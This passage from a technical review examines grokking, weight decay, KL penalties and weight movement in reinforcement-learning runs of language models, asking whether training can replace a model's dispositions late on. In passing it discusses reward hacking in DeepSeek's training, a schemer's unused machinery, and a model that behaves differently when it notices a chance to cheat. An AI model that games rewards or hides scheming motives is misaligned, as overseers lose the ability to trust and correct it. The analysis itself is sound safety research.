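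On this account, weight decay works because it pulls the weights back along the scaling direction, which prevents collapse and lets the rest of the gradient keep training the network. Varma and colleagues argued instead that weight decay favors the more efficient circuit. The two explanations may be more similar than they look. Prieto and colleagues cite Lyu and Li's theorem that, in networks of this kind, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the size of the weights, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. A bigger lead for weights of the same size is nearly what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. If so, the cross-entropy gradient itself favors the efficient solution, and weight decay mainly helps training reach it.

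Power and colleagues' million-step run generalized without weight decay despite the risk of softmax collapse, probably in part because it trained on half of the table, and larger training sets delay collapse. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that Adam's occasional sudden spikes in loss can bring a network out of collapse, but they haven't tested this.

There is little sign that the same problem limits ordinary language modeling. Prieto and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for one epoch on Wikipedia text and measured how often the true next token was among its top five predictions. Their replacement for the softmax reduced this accuracy from 60.5% to 51.9%. Removing the scaling direction instead reduced it slightly, to 59.6%. A model that cannot memorize its training text does not reach the near-zero loss at which training can stall.

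### Slow features and leftover error

A simpler model gives exact conditions for generalizing late without weight decay. In Gning and Dohmatob (2026), *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals $\varepsilon y$, so it always reveals the label, but $\varepsilon$ is small. The other $d$ inputs, $z$, are random noise. The model predicts

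$$f(x) = uv\,(\varepsilon y) + z\cdot w$$

and learns $u$, $v$ and $w$ by minimizing squared error on $n$ examples. The quantity $\theta = \varepsilon uv$ measures how much of the right answer comes from the core feature, with 1 as the ideal.

The noise weights $w$ move first, because chance correlations in a finite dataset let them fit most of the labels. Let $q$ be the share of the squared error that they cannot remove, which is about $1 - d/n$. From then on, without weight decay,

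$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta), \qquad w \approx (1-\theta)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the best fit using noise alone. The first equation describes slow S-shaped growth, driven by the error that memorization left behind. According to the second, the memorized fit shrinks as the core feature takes over and vanishes when $\theta$ reaches 1. This is late replacement with no weight decay at all. Ordinary gradients remove the old solution, because keeping it would make the predictions overshoot.

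Gning and Dohmatob ran this with 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, so memorization left about a tenth of the squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the characteristic time of the slow phase, $1/(2\varepsilon q)$, is 500 units. The core coefficient has to reach 0.83 before test accuracy reaches 95%, because until then the memorized part makes too many predictions wrong.

Weight decay only hinders learning here. With weight decay $\lambda$, the core coefficient settles at about $1-\lambda/(\varepsilon q)$, which is zero at these settings when $\lambda = 0.001$. The network then never learns the rule, although the same weight decay would seem negligible in a modular-addition experiment.

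The result changes if there are more noise inputs than examples. The model can then fit the training data exactly by memorizing it, which leaves no error to strengthen the core feature, and test accuracy stays at chance. The setup is artificial in one important respect, since the model is given the right feature and only has to amplify it. But it shows that an early solution that fits the training data perfectly can prevent the model from learning one that generalizes better.

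Its fast and slow phases resemble those in a more general explanation of grokking, in which a network moves from a "lazy" regime, where its features are fixed, to a "rich" one, where it learns new features. While the weights are close to their starting values, small changes in them have almost linear effects on the outputs, so training amounts to reweighting the features that the random starting weights provide. A large enough network can fit its training data this way, but it fails on new inputs because those features have little to do with the task. Generalization comes later, when the weights have moved far enough to change the features.

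Good evidence supports this account of the delay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports, in its survey of earlier work, that Kumar and colleagues (2024) could produce or remove grokking on polynomial regression, handwritten digits and modular addition by adjusting how strongly a network starts out in the fixed-feature regime. Some of these networks needed no weight decay, but they were shallow and trained on squared error, which unlike cross-entropy penalizes logits that overshoot. In Prieto and colleagues' replications, deeper networks and those trained with cross-entropy didn't generalize without regularization at any setting of this starting condition. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) got a network to generalize with large starting weights and no weight decay, but they held its weight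 norm constant, which also blocks runaway scaling.

Starting with fixed features therefore explains why generalization is late. It doesn't explain what makes a network leave them after it has fitted its data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* gives that role to weight decay, which never lets the fit become perfect. The theory divides the network's output into components. If the current features can express component $j$ with strength $\Lambda_j$, the fraction of it that remains as error after fitting is

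$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda_j + D\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the suitably normalized weight decay and $D$ is the power by which the outputs grow when all weights are scaled up (2 for a network with one hidden layer). If $D = 2$ and a component's strength is 100 times $\lambda$, about 2% of it remains as error. If its strength only equals $\lambda$, two-thirds remains. The largest relative errors are thus in the components that the current features express worst, and these errors push the network to strengthen the missing features. In a network learning addition modulo 97, the periodic structure that the task requires kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had saturated.

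The theory also predicts that weight decay can be too strong, because it shrinks the new features while the error builds them up. A grid of 7,560 small networks, each trained for 24,000 steps at a different combination of learning rate and weight decay, showed the expected regions. Networks with too little of either only memorized, those in a middle band grokked, and those with too much weight decay failed. A smaller grid of transformers gave similar results. A weak point in the derivation is its assumption that the leftover error strengthens the useful features instead of weakening them, though the experiments give this some support.

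The theory covers networks that are trained on squared error and can fit their data, so it does not contradict the experiments without weight decay. In the networks it covers, only weight decay keeps the error above zero. Gning and Dohmatob's model keeps some error because its noise inputs cannot fit everything, and cross-entropy loss stays above zero as long as the arithmetic is precise enough. In all three cases, the early solution gets most or all of the training answers right but leaves some loss, which a slower solution then reduces.

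### When very long training destroys the rule

Removing weight decay can also make a general solution less durable. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, or 2 million epochs. Without weight decay, test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. In a matching run with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak. Although this coefficient is small, the decay timescale at their learning rate of 0.0005 is 200,000 steps, so the run lasted 50 timescales.

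The same thing happened to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. By Prakash and Martin's own figures, both networks stayed well above chance, although they describe test accuracy as collapsing "back to chance". Chance is 10% for the digits and below 1% for the addition task.

Measurements of the weights suggest damage to the rule more than a switch to a different solution. At peak accuracy, three frequencies carried about 89% of the strength of the transformer's input embedding (the layer that represents each number). After the collapse, they were still the three strongest but carried only about 12%. A few weights had also become extremely large. In the digit network, the first layer developed patterns that looked like individual digits, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorized prototypes. Fewer of these abnormalities appeared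 with weight decay.

The data stayed the same in these runs, whereas in ungrokking Varma and colleagues had to shrink the dataset to make memorization more efficient than the rule. Prakash and Martin don't establish what kept moving the weights. Adam may be partly responsible, because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so can take sizable steps even when gradients are tiny. The evidence that weight decay prevents the loss comes from the digit experiment, which tested a single nonzero coefficient. Still, the runs show that a network with nothing restraining its weights can lose a good solution even when no better-rewarded alternative is available.

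### Delayed generalization on fresh text

All the experiments so far train on a small, fixed dataset. Language-model pre-training is closer to reinforcement learning in this respect because the model rarely sees the same passage twice. But this makes grokking hard to define, because there is no fixed set of training examples for the model to fit before it generalizes to a matching set of unseen ones.

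Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, avoid this problem by using sentence pairs from a grammar test called BLiMP. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and a slightly different, unacceptable one. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so chance is 50%. From each sentence, they take the shortest phrase that contains both the difference and the context needed to judge it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase appears word for word in the run's training text, and as unexposed otherwise. An unexposed pair is new only in its wording, since the training text will include other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule.

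Three 60-million-parameter models were trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, a small part of the available corpus, and tested every 100 steps. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed pairs.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Delay in each run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | Raymond is selling this sketch. | Raymond is selling this sketches. | 500, 200, 100 |
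| Subject–verb agreement, verb changed | Paula references Robert. | Paula reference Robert. | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject–verb agreement, noun changed | The students perform. | The student perform. | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | The mushroom went bad. | The mushroom gone bad. | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There" with raising predicates | There is soon to be a cat existing. | The same sentence with "willing" in place of "soon" | 500, 400, 400 |

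Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally showed the same order. Weight decay is an unlikely cause because, at the run's learning rate of 0.001, even a coefficient of 0.1 would give a decay timescale of 10,000 steps, five times the length of the run.

To check that the delays weren't accidental, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes, 1,000 times for each phenomenon and run. Delays as long as the real ones were rare, except in one of the runs on determiner–noun agreement. This rules out group size as the explanation, but other differences between the groups could still explain the delays. For example, phrases found in web text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. The five phenomena are also a selected sample. BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs, and most dropped out because the models learned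 them too early or never learned them well, or because they had no suitable phrase. Of the six that remained, Muckatira and colleagues excluded one because it showed no delay.

The larger difference from grokking is that nothing had saturated. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, and accuracy on both groups was still rising for much of the run. The ordinary objective of predicting the next word is enough to explain why the model kept improving.

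For determiner–noun agreement, one attention head greatly increased its attention from the noun to the determiner between step 100 and the point at which the unexposed pairs reached 80%. The models' internal differences between acceptable and unacceptable sentences also spread over more dimensions. These results show a general ability growing, but not that the models first stored the exposed phrases separately or that such a store later disappeared. Researchers could test for this by disabling the heads that carry the general ability, early and late in training, and checking whether the models still get only the exposed phrases right. Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss is a test of this kind. So far, the evidence fits a new ability added to what the models already knew at least as well as it fits a general ability replacing stored phrases.

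### What still separates reinforcement learning

Weak weight decay alone therefore does not rule out a language model replacing one finished solution with another late in training. It is harder to judge whether the lack of repeated data rules this out. A model can generalize late on fresh text, but the grammar experiments contain no clear case of such a replacement, and the clear cases all come from small datasets that a network can memorize.

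In every one of these experiments, something still has to keep changing the weights. A network with zero gradient and no weight decay stays as it is. Cross-entropy keeps changing the weights by itself, but reward stops doing so once every rollout scores the same. A reinforcement-learning run at full reward is therefore closer to Gning and Dohmatob's model with more noise inputs than examples, in which the early solution fits perfectly and the alternative stops growing.

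Real runs often level off below full reward, and the prompts that a model still sometimes fails keep producing gradients. Those gradients could favor a new disposition over an old one, but only if the new one does better on those prompts. If two dispositions earn exactly the same reward, only weight decay or something else in the training setup could favor one over the other, and the size of that effect in practice depends on the settings and on how long developers train.

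## DeepSeek-R1 and other published recipes: passes, weight decay and weight movement

In the few reinforcement-learning runs with published settings, training is far too short for weight decay to replace one solution with another as it does in modular addition. Another mechanism could still do so, because reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior a great deal while barely changing its weights.

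### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights. Fixed rules rewarded right answers and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the run took 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the KL coefficient was 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

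DeepSeek says the run lasted 1.6 epochs, which does not match its data table. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, so 1.6 epochs would require a pool of 208,000. The table, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists only 80,000 reasoning questions. The supplement's text adds a set of bug-fixing problems, which brings the total to 88,000. With either total, the run would have made about four passes. The table may describe the data for R1 and not for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek doesn't say so.

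The difference between these figures hardly affects the comparison with grokking, because Nanda and colleagues' network trained on each pair about 10,000 times before it generalized, whereas R1-Zero trained on each question between two and four times on average and generated new answers each time.

R1-Zero's behavior did change late in the run. It almost never wrote the word "wait" while reasoning early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000. This does not count as late replacement here, because performance had not levelled off. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length to that change.

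Some of the questions were close to saturation, though. Accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there on the three easiest of five difficulty levels in a standard set of math problems. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run. Meanwhile, words that signal reflection, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek doesn't break the word counts down by difficulty, but training on hard questions probably changed how the model reasoned on easy ones too. A disposition could change in the same way on prompts where reward has stopped rising, as long as the change still raises reward on other prompts.

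The part of R1's training that most resembles alignment training was much shorter. R1 went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, and the second lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against such models led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring. In one example from DeepSeek's supplement, the reward kept rising for about 700 steps while performance on programming problems fell. Developers who stop early for this reason also leave little time for one learned solution to replace another late in training, as happens in grokking.

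### Recipes from 2026

The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not publish the learning rates, weight decay or step counts of their reinforcement-learning runs. DeepSeek was unusually open. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. The other published settings come from open models, most of them much smaller.

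*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to write and improve machine-learning programs. Its reinforcement learning used a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on mathematics, code and science. They used 64 prompts per step for 1,000 steps, which amounts to only 1.1 to 1.5 passes over pools of 57,000 or 43,000 prompts. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems without the KL penalty.

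Neither DeepSeek nor Runwal and colleagues list a weight-decay coefficient among their reinforcement-learning settings, so the last two columns of the table use *Frontis-MA1*'s coefficient of 0.1 for every run. These columns show the decay timescale and how much weight decay alone would shrink the weights.

| Run | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Steps | Decay timescale (steps) | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
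| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 10,400 | 3.3 million | 0.31% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | none | 400 | 3.3 million | 0.012% |
| Runwal and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷, falling linearly | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 million at the start | 0.0025% |
| *Frontis-MA1* | 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 10 million | 0.1% per 10,000 steps |

### What weight decay can do in one run

In *Frontis-MA1*, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or 0.9999999, at each step. After 10,000 steps, a weight that received no gradient would still have 99.9% of its original size. Networks learning modular addition with ample data needed between one and ten decay timescales to generalize. R1-Zero's run would cover about 0.003 of a timescale, even if DeepSeek used a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1.

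Training for longer would not easily close this gap. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000. A single decay timescale would require 320 such runs, or about seven years and $65 million on the same hardware. In *Frontis-MA1*, the model's programs have to run before it can learn from them. In one run, each block of rollouts took 51 minutes on average and provided two updates. At that rate, ten million updates would take about 480 years.

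Developers could shorten the decay timescale by raising the learning rate or the weight-decay coefficient, but they have little room to raise the learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, training became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Fitting one decay timescale into 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would require a coefficient of 100, a thousand times *Frontis-MA1*'s value.

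These comparisons assume that the delay grows in proportion to the decay timescale. The weaker exponents fitted in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* give a shorter delay. Truong and colleagues' networks needed 2,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay coefficient of 1. Extrapolating from that to R1-Zero's learning rate and a coefficient of 0.1 gives about 170,000 steps with the fitted exponents, compared with seven million under proportionality. Even the lower figure is 16 times the length of R1-Zero's run. The extrapolation goes far beyond the networks used for the fit, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but both estimates put a replacement well after the end of the run.

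Mallen suggests that a schemer's unused machinery might atrophy, but the same arithmetic makes weight decay an unlikely cause. At *Frontis-MA1*'s settings, 10,000 steps of weight decay would shrink an unused circuit's weights by only 0.1%. Even if the circuit's signal passed through 20 layers of such weights in succession, its output would fall by only about 2%. Atrophy on this timescale would have to come from gradients, for example because the machinery interferes with something that earns reward or because training reuses its weights for another purpose.

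### How far reinforcement learning moves the weights

Since weight decay changes the weights so little, it might seem safe to ignore it. But reinforcement learning as a whole moves them very little too. Runwal and colleagues measured the movement in two models with 8 billion parameters, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. They compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, an extra stage in which a pre-trained model learns to predict about 27 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and science. Their measure is the relative change

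$$\delta = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ are the weights before and after a stage. The last column of the table shows the share of 200 held-out mathematics problems that each model solved before and after the stage, averaged over eight attempts.

| Model and stage | Relative change | Weights that changed by more than 1% | Problems solved |
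|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, mid-training | 0.175 | 90.7% | 16.9% → 75.5% |
| Granite-3.3, reinforcement learning | 0.0003 | 4.1% | 75.5% → 79.5% |
| Nemotron-H, mid-training | 0.112 | 97.3% | 66.6% → 61.6% |
| Nemotron-H, reinforcement learning | 0.0003 | 6.5% | 61.6% → 83.0% |

Mid-training moved the weights 370 to 580 times as far as reinforcement learning did. Runwal and colleagues interpret this as a difference in kind, with mid-training restructuring the model and reinforcement learning refining it. But their mid-training also used a learning rate 100 times as high and 25 times as many steps. With Adam-type optimizers, step length depends mostly on the learning rate. If successive steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. The settings alone would then give a ratio of 100 × √25 = 500, which is within the measured range,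 so they may explain most of the difference.

Runwal and colleagues also tracked when the weights moved, up to step 960. They call the optimization "front-loaded" because most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, 80% of it had happened by step 400. However, their learning rate fell linearly throughout. If it reached zero at step 1,000, the first 400 steps contain 64% of the learning rate summed over the run, so the weights would have slowed down even if the gradients had stayed the same size. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing left for training to change.

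If Runwal and colleagues used a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 in reinforcement learning, as they did in mid-training, decay would have shrunk the weights by 0.0025%. That is a small but not negligible share, about a twelfth, of the measured total movement of 0.03%.

Decay's share should grow in longer runs. A full Adam step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, and decay changes it by $\eta\lambda|w|$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $|w|$ the size of the weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.02, decay is 500 times smaller than the gradient step, whatever the learning rate. But decay always pulls towards zero, while gradient steps partly cancel each other. If they cancel as a random walk does, the ratio of the two movements after $T$ steps is about

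$$\lambda\,|w|\,\sqrt{T}$$

By this estimate, the movement from weight decay is 6% of the movement from gradient updates after 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000, and the two are equal after 250,000. The random-walk assumption is crude, because gradients that consistently improve the reward do not cancel. Such gradients would make decay's share smaller.

Weight decay can therefore account for a noticeable part of the weight movement and still be too small to remove anything. To weaken an old solution substantially, decay must shrink the weights by a large fraction of their size, no matter how little the gradients move them.

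### Rounding and sparse updates

Several teams have found that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, but much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning edits only a small circuit. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports changes in only 5–30% of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models.

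Training systems usually run the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. An update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size does not change its value in this format. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam step can change only weights smaller than about 0.0008, and most weights are at least ten times larger. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights were unchanged after each step, even though about 99% had received a nonzero gradient. The usual systems also keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so a weight that looks frozen in bfloat16 may be moving steadily in the 32-bit copy. Small updates accumulate there until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value.

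*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged in bfloat16, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity of the weight changes disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts.

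Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, since visible changes fall in similar places across runs. The five runs started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one set of attention weights, the positions that changed in two runs overlapped by 58% on average, compared with 43% expected by chance. Rounding would produce some of this overlap, because the runs began with the same small weights, and those are the weights whose changes remain visible after rounding. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to the structure that pre-training leaves in the model, which steers updates away from the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly.

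Runwal and colleagues' figure of about 5% depends on a threshold rather than on rounding, but it also overstates how selective the changes are. If 5% of the weights, all of typical size, had changed by 1%, the model's overall relative change would have been 0.01 × √0.05, or about 0.002. They measured 0.0003, so the weights that crossed the threshold must be mostly small ones, where a tiny change is a large percentage. With a threshold of 0.1%, the share of Granite-3.3's weights counted as changed rises to about 18%.

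The changes also spread to more weights as reinforcement learning continues. In Runwal and colleagues' runs, the share of weights past the 1% threshold grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5–6% at step 960. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found the same trend, while accuracy went up and down. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, two models from an unusually long training program of over 3,000 steps had 36–38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 46–54% for three other models with the same starting point. We can't tell from these counts whether the later changes replace anything.

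*Sparsity Curse* also compared the updates from different reinforcement-learning runs and concluded that the runs find different shortcuts, whereas supervised fine-tuning converges on shared directions. This is weak evidence against low path dependence in reinforcement learning, since similar runs end at the same solution in Hubinger's picture. The evidence is weak because different weights can produce the same behavior, as they did in Nanda and colleagues' five networks.

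Rounding can eliminate weight decay. In bfloat16, *Frontis-MA1*'s multiplier of 0.9999999 rounds to exactly 1, so a system that kept no 32-bit copy of the weights would have no weight decay. In 32-bit arithmetic the multiplier stays below 1, but one much closer to 1 would not, because the largest representable number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the product of learning rate and coefficient falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, the multiplier rounds to 1, and decay has no effect in a program that applies it as a separate multiplication. With a coefficient of 0.1, Runwal and colleagues' schedule would fall below that threshold at about step 400 of 1,000. A nonzero coefficient in a published recipe therefore doesn't guarantee that decay acts throughout the run.

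### What the KL penalty preserves

Unlike weight decay, the KL penalty acts on a model's outputs and pulls them towards those of an earlier model. Its strength follows from the formula for $D_i$. Let $x$ be the reference model's probability for a rollout divided by the current model's. Raising the logarithm of the current model's probability by a small amount changes $D_i = x - \log x - 1$ by $1 - x$ times that amount. The penalty therefore acts on the rollout like an additional advantage of

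$$\beta\,(x-1)$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Suppose the current model is twice as likely as the reference model to write a certain answer, so that $x = 0.5$. With R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty contributes −0.0005. A right answer in a group where 15 of 16 are right has an advantage of 0.26, about 500 times as large. While rollouts still differ in reward, a penalty this weak can hardly prevent a change that the reward favors.

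If all rollouts for a question earn the same reward, the penalty is the only part of the objective that still produces a gradient for that question, and it pulls the model back towards what the reference model would have written. This works against late replacement of one disposition by another, whichever came first. The penalty would slightly discourage a well-behaved model from starting to write out reasoning about how to please the grader, but it would help preserve that habit if the reference model already had it.

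But the penalty is the same for two motives that produce the same text, and it applies only to training prompts. A model could therefore change what it would do elsewhere without any penalty, as long as it kept writing the same things in training.

Refreshing the reference model loosens the restraint further. At each refresh, $x$ returns to 1 and the penalty vanishes. The model is then compared only with a more recent copy of itself, so the penalty restrains sudden changes in what it writes but lets gradual ones accumulate. R1-Zero's reference changed 25 times before the end of the run. DeepSeek explains that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration and stability. Runwal and colleagues used a coefficient 50 times as large, but they also kept updating the reference.

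Zhu and colleagues prove that when a model learns from its own rollouts, each update can change its output probabilities only by a limited amount, even without a KL penalty. This limit also applies only to single steps, so thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change.

### Large changes in behavior from small changes in weights

The small movement of the weights is no reassurance that a model's dispositions have barely changed, because Runwal and colleagues' results show that small movements can have large effects. Reinforcement learning changed Nemotron-H's weights by 0.03% and raised its score on the mathematics problems by 21 percentage points. Mid-training had moved the weights several hundred times as far and slightly reduced the score.

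Similar amounts of weight movement can produce very different results, depending on what the model has already learned. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Granite-3.3, the weights moved about as far without mid-training as with it (0.0004 against 0.0003), but the final mathematics score was about 37 points lower without it.

They also ran 200 texts of each of three types (encyclopedia articles, web pages and school mathematics problems) through each model before and after reinforcement learning. For each layer, they checked whether the model still represented the same texts as similar to each other. The score, where 1 means an identical pattern of similarities, stayed above 0.998 in every layer of the three models they tested. Mid-training, by contrast, reduced it to about 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H on the mathematics problems.

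This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly uses representations the model already has. But it is poor evidence that motives stay the same, because the score hardly moved even when Nemotron-H's problem-solving improved greatly. The method averages a model's internal activity over a whole text, and none of the texts gave the model a reason to behave differently depending on its motives. For example, a change that affects behavior only when a model notices a chance to cheat could easily leave the score near 1.

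In another test, Runwal and colleagues blended the weights from before and after reinforcement learning in different proportions and measured how many problems each blend solved. For Granite-3.3 and a third model, LLaMA-3.1, performance rose steadily as the blend moved closer to the trained model, with no sharp drop in between. This fits a gradual strengthening of existing abilities better than a jump to a separate solution. However, the test measured only mathematical performance, so it could not distinguish between two motives that would lead a model to solve the same problems equally well.

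These results make it unlikely that runs of this kind clear an old solution out of the weights late in training. In Truong and colleagues' modular-addition networks, the weight norm fell severalfold as the rule displaced memorization. A 0.03% change in the weights is far too small for that kind of removal. If reinforcement learning replaces a motive, it more likely does so by changing which of the model's existing dispositions controls its behavior. Most of what produced the old motive would then remain in the weights, and a little further training might bring that motive back, whether it was good or bad.

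## Two reinforcement-learning experiments that resemble grokking

Two teams that trained language models with reinforcement learning have compared their results to grokking. One trained a model on a single mathematics problem and found that it kept improving on other problems after it had mastered that one. The other trained a model on programming puzzles, and the model failed for hundreds of steps before it suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them. Training reward had saturated before the late improvement only in the first experiment, so that experiment bears more directly on late replacement.

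### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. The main training problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, when pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the speed. The exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the dataset lists 12.8. Before reinforcement learning, the model usually set the problem up correctly. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it had to learn, in part, to give a slightly wrong answer.

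Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with 8 rollouts per copy. The longest run lasted 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts at one problem. The algorithm was GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a matching answer.

The best result came from a different training problem, in geometry, which raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost the same scores (73.6% and 35.9%).

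Training accuracy saturated before step 100 on both the sail problem and the geometry problem. Average test accuracy then rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 in the sail run, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in the geometry run. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the 1,209 problems, where training accuracy had still not saturated after 2,000 steps and test accuracy stopped improving around step 1,000.

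Their measurements at six points in the sail run show how the gain was spread over time. The last column gives the share of responses that marked a final answer in the required format.

| Step | MATH500 accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

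Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came in the first 60 steps. The next 1,800 steps added 4.2 points, or 21 of 500 problems. In Power and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, almost all the improvement on unseen equations came after the network had fitted its training data.

The late gain is also less certain than the early one. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps, and the two runs had their best average test scores at steps 1,540 and 2,000. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by its test score exaggerates the improvement. Small technical changes can also move these scores. Storing the untrained model's weights in a different number format changed its average from 17.6% to 19.6%. The geometry run's 9.9-point gain is harder to dismiss as noise, but Wang and colleagues don't explain why they measure the gain from step 500 when training accuracy had saturated before step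 100. If test accuracy fell in between, part of the gain only made up for that drop.

### Why the reward signal fades

GRPO learns from a group of rollouts only if their rewards differ. Suppose that each of the $G$ rollouts in a group succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group therefore carries a signal with probability

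$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The table applies this to groups of 8 and to a batch of 128 such groups, as in the one-problem runs.

| Success rate | Groups that carry a signal | Expected number in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 127 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 73 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | 0.1 |

Near saturation, the probability that a group is useful is roughly $G(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth also cuts the number of useful groups to a tenth. The remaining useful groups produce a strong signal, since a single failure among eight rollouts has an advantage of −2.65, but the signal disappears once there are no more failures.

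Training on one problem continues to produce a signal for unusually long, because the model attempts the problem 1,024 times at every step. Even at a success rate of 99.9%, 64% of steps would include at least one failure. In an ordinary run, each question comes up once per pass. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 16 rollouts per question, a question with the same success rate would produce a signal about once in 63 passes, and R1-Zero's training made between two and four passes. Reward on such a question would almost never correct a change in how the model solved it, unless the change caused more failures.

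Two models with the same average accuracy can have different amounts of signal left. A model with a 95% chance of solving each question gets a signal from about a third of its groups of 8 attempts, while one that always solves 95% of the questions and never solves the rest gets none.

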